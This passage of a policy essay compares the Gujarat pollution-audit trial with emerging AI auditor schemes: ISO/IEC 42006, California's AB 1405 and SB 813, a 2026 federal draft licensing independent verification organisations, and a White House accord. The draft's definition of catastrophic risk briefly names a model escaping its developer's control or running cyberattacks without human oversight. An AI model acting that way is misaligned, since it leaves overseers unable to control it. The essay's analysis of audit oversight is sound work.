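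*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 of these factories. Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Some auditors probably took no measurements, since factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant.

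For about half the factories, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Nine auditing firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully under the new one, even though their qualifications had not changed. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them.

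Competence can't replace independence, because an audit is useful only if the auditor both finds the fault and reports it. Exams and training help auditors find faults, but a better chemist who wanted to keep the client could have written the same false report. The threat of decertification should have encouraged honesty, but it did little while hardly anyone checked the readings.

Short and colleagues found that auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did. The difference is about 0.6 violations per audit, roughly as much as four more training courses would add. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one. An AI company that wanted a certificate for a biased hiring tool could likewise look for a lenient auditor.

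Raji and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator or accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. They cite the Gujarat trial as evidence for central payment, but Duflo and colleagues tested all four changes together and could not isolate the effect of each. They think the changes depended on one another. A factory could have bribed an auditor on a fixed fee if there had been no repeat measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought in work if auditors had not been randomly assigned. A central fund for AI audits might achieve much less if nobody checked the auditors' results.

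AI auditors' work would be harder to check than that of the auditors in Gujarat. There, engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements, testing for the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. AI auditors have no shared method, so two honest auditors can reach different results on the same hiring tool. The field would need common standards for what to measure and how before anyone could use a second audit to catch a dishonest auditor.

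## Schemes, bills and pledges up to December 2026

Some of the common standards that AI auditing lacked in 2022 now exist, and legislators have begun to regulate auditors. The main schemes ask very different things of them:

| Scheme | Who it covers | Who grants and can withdraw the credential | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Bodies that certify companies' management of AI; voluntary | An accreditation body | Competent auditors and sound procedures |
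| Lead auditor certificate | Individuals; voluntary | A certification body such as PECB | An exam pass and audit experience |
| California's AB 1405, from 2029 | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | A state agency | No test, but details of the business and its methods |
| Federal draft bill of June 2026 | Auditors of the largest AI developers | The head of a federal centre | Independence and an adequate audit plan |
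| White House accord of September 2026 | External auditors of six companies | Nobody | Nothing specified |

Under all of these arrangements the auditee still chooses its auditor and would normally pay for the audit, as the factories did in Gujarat.

### ISO's chain of certificates

In late 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard that sets requirements for a company's AI management system. This system consists of the policies, responsibilities and routine checks with which the company governs the AI it builds or uses. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the certification bodies that audit companies against 42001. According to ISO (2025), it adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditation bodies can use 42006 to assess the certification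 bodies that audit against 42001.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, has certified KPMG Australia against ISO/IEC 42001. For an accredited certificate of this kind, an accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, first examines the certification body's auditors and procedures. The certification body then sends auditors to the company to read its policies and records and interview staff. If the company meets the standard, the certification body issues a certificate. It can later withdraw the certificate, and the accreditation body can withdraw the certification body's accreditation.

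KPMG Australia's certificate covers how the firm manages its own AI and does not show that it can audit anyone else's. BSI awarded it before 42006 came out, when certifiers had only general rules. When BSI (2025) announced the new standard, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and a shortage of qualified auditors. Hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, a broad term for checking and vouching for AI systems, and many also developed AI, which raised doubts about their independence. BSI has a commercial interest because it sells copies of the standards and certification against 42001, but its concern about developers who sell assurance resembles the older worry about accountants who also sold consulting.

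The British government hopes that this market will grow quickly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in it and estimated that they had added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. That figure could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to wider AI adoption, which would take growth of about 30% a year. Independent third-party firms, which the department considered particularly important, made up a relatively small part of the market. Growth on that scale would need many new auditors, and a slow or expensive entry requirement could hold it back. This was one reason Raji and colleagues preferred accreditation to licensing.

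Accreditation under 42006 is voluntary, so a certification body without it can still sell certificates. A customer who sees "ISO 42001 certified" on a website has to find out who issued the certificate and whether the issuer was accredited.

Individual auditors can also obtain certificates. ISO/IEC 17024 sets requirements for the bodies that examine and certify people. PECB, one such body, requires candidates for its ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor certificate to pass an exam and have 300 hours of audit experience (about seven and a half working weeks). Some new CPAs have less auditing experience than that. However, a candidate could meet the hours requirement with audits that missed serious faults.

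### Why a certified company can still sell a biased tool

A certificate under 42001 covers the management system, and an auditor can award it without testing a model. If a company that sells a hiring tool applies for certification, the auditor asks whether the company has a procedure for assessing bias, who is responsible for it, whether staff followed it and what they did with the results. The auditor does not have to run the tool on job applications. If the procedure allows an impact ratio of 0.6, the company's records could be in order while the tool passes women at 60% of the rate for men. A careful auditor might question that threshold, but would be judging the company's reasoning about risk rather than measuring the tool.

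Auditing management is still worthwhile because a test result applies to only one version of a system, and the company may release another next month. A certificate confirming that the company has a sound procedure for testing each new version may remain informative for longer than the test result. But a customer who sees the certificate may assume that somebody has tested the product.

### California's registry

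California is the first of these jurisdictions to require a credential by law. Its bill, AB 1405, originally required AI auditors to "enroll" with the state. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that the responsible agency expected enrolment to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Legislators revived it in 2026, replacing enrolment with a registry, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

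The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 unless they have registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. Because unregistered auditors may not do this work, registration is a form of licensing, but the agency does not test anyone's competence. Applicants must supply:

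- their business name and contact details
- the California laws under which they conduct audits
- any certifications or accreditations they hold
- a description of their services in at most 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, with the standards they apply and the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate.

An auditor with no certifications can leave that part blank. The law requires the people assigned to an audit to have the necessary knowledge and skills between them, but the auditor decides whether they do. The agency would normally learn of a bad decision only after the audit. Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but many kinds of AI audit have no appropriate standards.

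Registered auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, and the agency's website must carry a prominent statement that registration is not a state endorsement. Customers will see the number more often than the statement, and some will probably take the number for a mark of quality.

The independence rules are more detailed than New York City's. Auditors may not assess their own work or accept an audit if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. The law expressly permits reasonable payment for the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals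 to seek, negotiate or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they may apply for one as soon as they finish.

The report goes to the auditee, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. It must disclose the limits of the audit, including any significant gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. If the company shared the report, this would help a reader judge whether the company had kept the scope narrow for its own benefit.

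Licensed accountants must register, but they automatically satisfy the law's requirements on independence, competence and the contents of reports if they follow their own profession's rules and the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Unlike other AI auditors, accountants therefore have an overseer that can take away their licence. This arrangement also relies on a qualification designed for another job, and information systems are only an optional part of the exam.

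The agency can remove any other auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state's attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem. The law lets the agency investigate complaints but does not provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. Complaints are a poor way to find lenient audits, because the auditee has no reason to object to one and outsiders may never see the report. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to complain, and the law forbids auditors from silencing or retaliating against them.

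Annual fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If that cost were still $5 million to $10 million and 524 auditors registered, as many as there were assurance companies in Britain, each would have to pay about $9,500 to $19,000 for fees alone to cover it. That would matter little to a large accounting firm but might matter to a small non-profit. The law probably doesn't cover journalists or most outside researchers, because it defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, and these groups rarely examine a company's internal controls.

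Newsom signed a second law, SB 813, on the same day. According to a press release on the California State Senate website, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must have appropriate expertise. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described them as "super-auditors" who could assess whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. California therefore requires auditors to register without testing their competence, and its expertise requirements apply only to those who join the voluntary scheme.

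Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI called them a step in the right direction, but said it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally.

### A federal licence, in draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a US House discussion draft of 2 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest AI developers to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) within a year of enactment and to undergo an audit every six months (section 112). It would apply to companies that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that earned, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in the previous year.

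The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, its procedure for getting faults corrected and how it would keep up with the technology. The director could grant a licence only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

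The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute in certain ways to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Those ways include helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escaping its developer's control. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

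No established test exists that the director or an IVO could use to settle that. Applicants would propose their own benchmarks, so two licensed IVOs might judge the same model differently, and a developer could hire the one whose benchmarks it expected to pass. The director could limit this by setting minimum requirements for audits. The draft doesn't require an IVO's staff to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience, although the lead auditor must certify in each report that the organisation was qualified to do the work.

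The draft addresses conflicts of interest by instructing the director to make IVOs report their sources of funding and revenue and review the independence of their own staff and leaders. It leaves most of the detail to later regulations, including how an IVO could be independent of the AI industry while depending on it for fees. This problem could be worse than in accounting because few companies would meet both the computing and revenue thresholds, so losing one client could cost an IVO a large share of its income.

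The draft is much stronger on access and discipline. Developers would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the IVO would have to report any significant restriction on its access. The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it misled the centre about its plan, lost its independence, or used methods that the technology had made obsolete. The director would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards.

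The director could also order an extra audit to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but those were random and unannounced, and the draft does not require a different IVO to do the second audit.

The draft would make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had audited, unless the victim could prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Immunity might persuade auditors to take on work where one mistake could bankrupt them. But victims could not sue over a merely careless audit, so the threat of losing the licence would matter more in disciplining IVOs. The public would find it hard to call for an IVO to lose its licence, because the draft exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests.

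Section 112 would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The first audit could be up to a year away, which would leave about two years to learn whether licensing worked. In September 2026, MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled and expected other states to follow California in 2027.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The companies promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside assessment, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally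 binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

For the third layer, each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The auditor assesses only whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", so it could truthfully report that a weak safeguard was working as the company intended. Under the federal draft, an IVO would also have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

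Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might, for example, hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards, or agree with its auditor on a scope that left out major risks. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business if companies had to use accredited assessors. But anyone can check whether the accord defines these things, and New York City's law did not specify auditors' qualifications either.

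Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of their work, with accreditation "where appropriate". She also points out that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills. People who test models for dangerous capabilities may know little about auditing a company's controls, and accountants may know little about testing models. She praises a product from the AICPA and AIUC, a company with its own standard for AI agents. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of companies' controls, with technical tests of the agents, which assessors repeat every quarter.

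The signatories could still fill the gap, since they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. If those standards covered auditors, the signatories would be deciding who was fit to audit them.

In early December the companies agreed on dates with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments, with SpaceX in place of xAI. Each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

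The commitments add no qualifications for the auditors and remain voluntary. The companies will have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.
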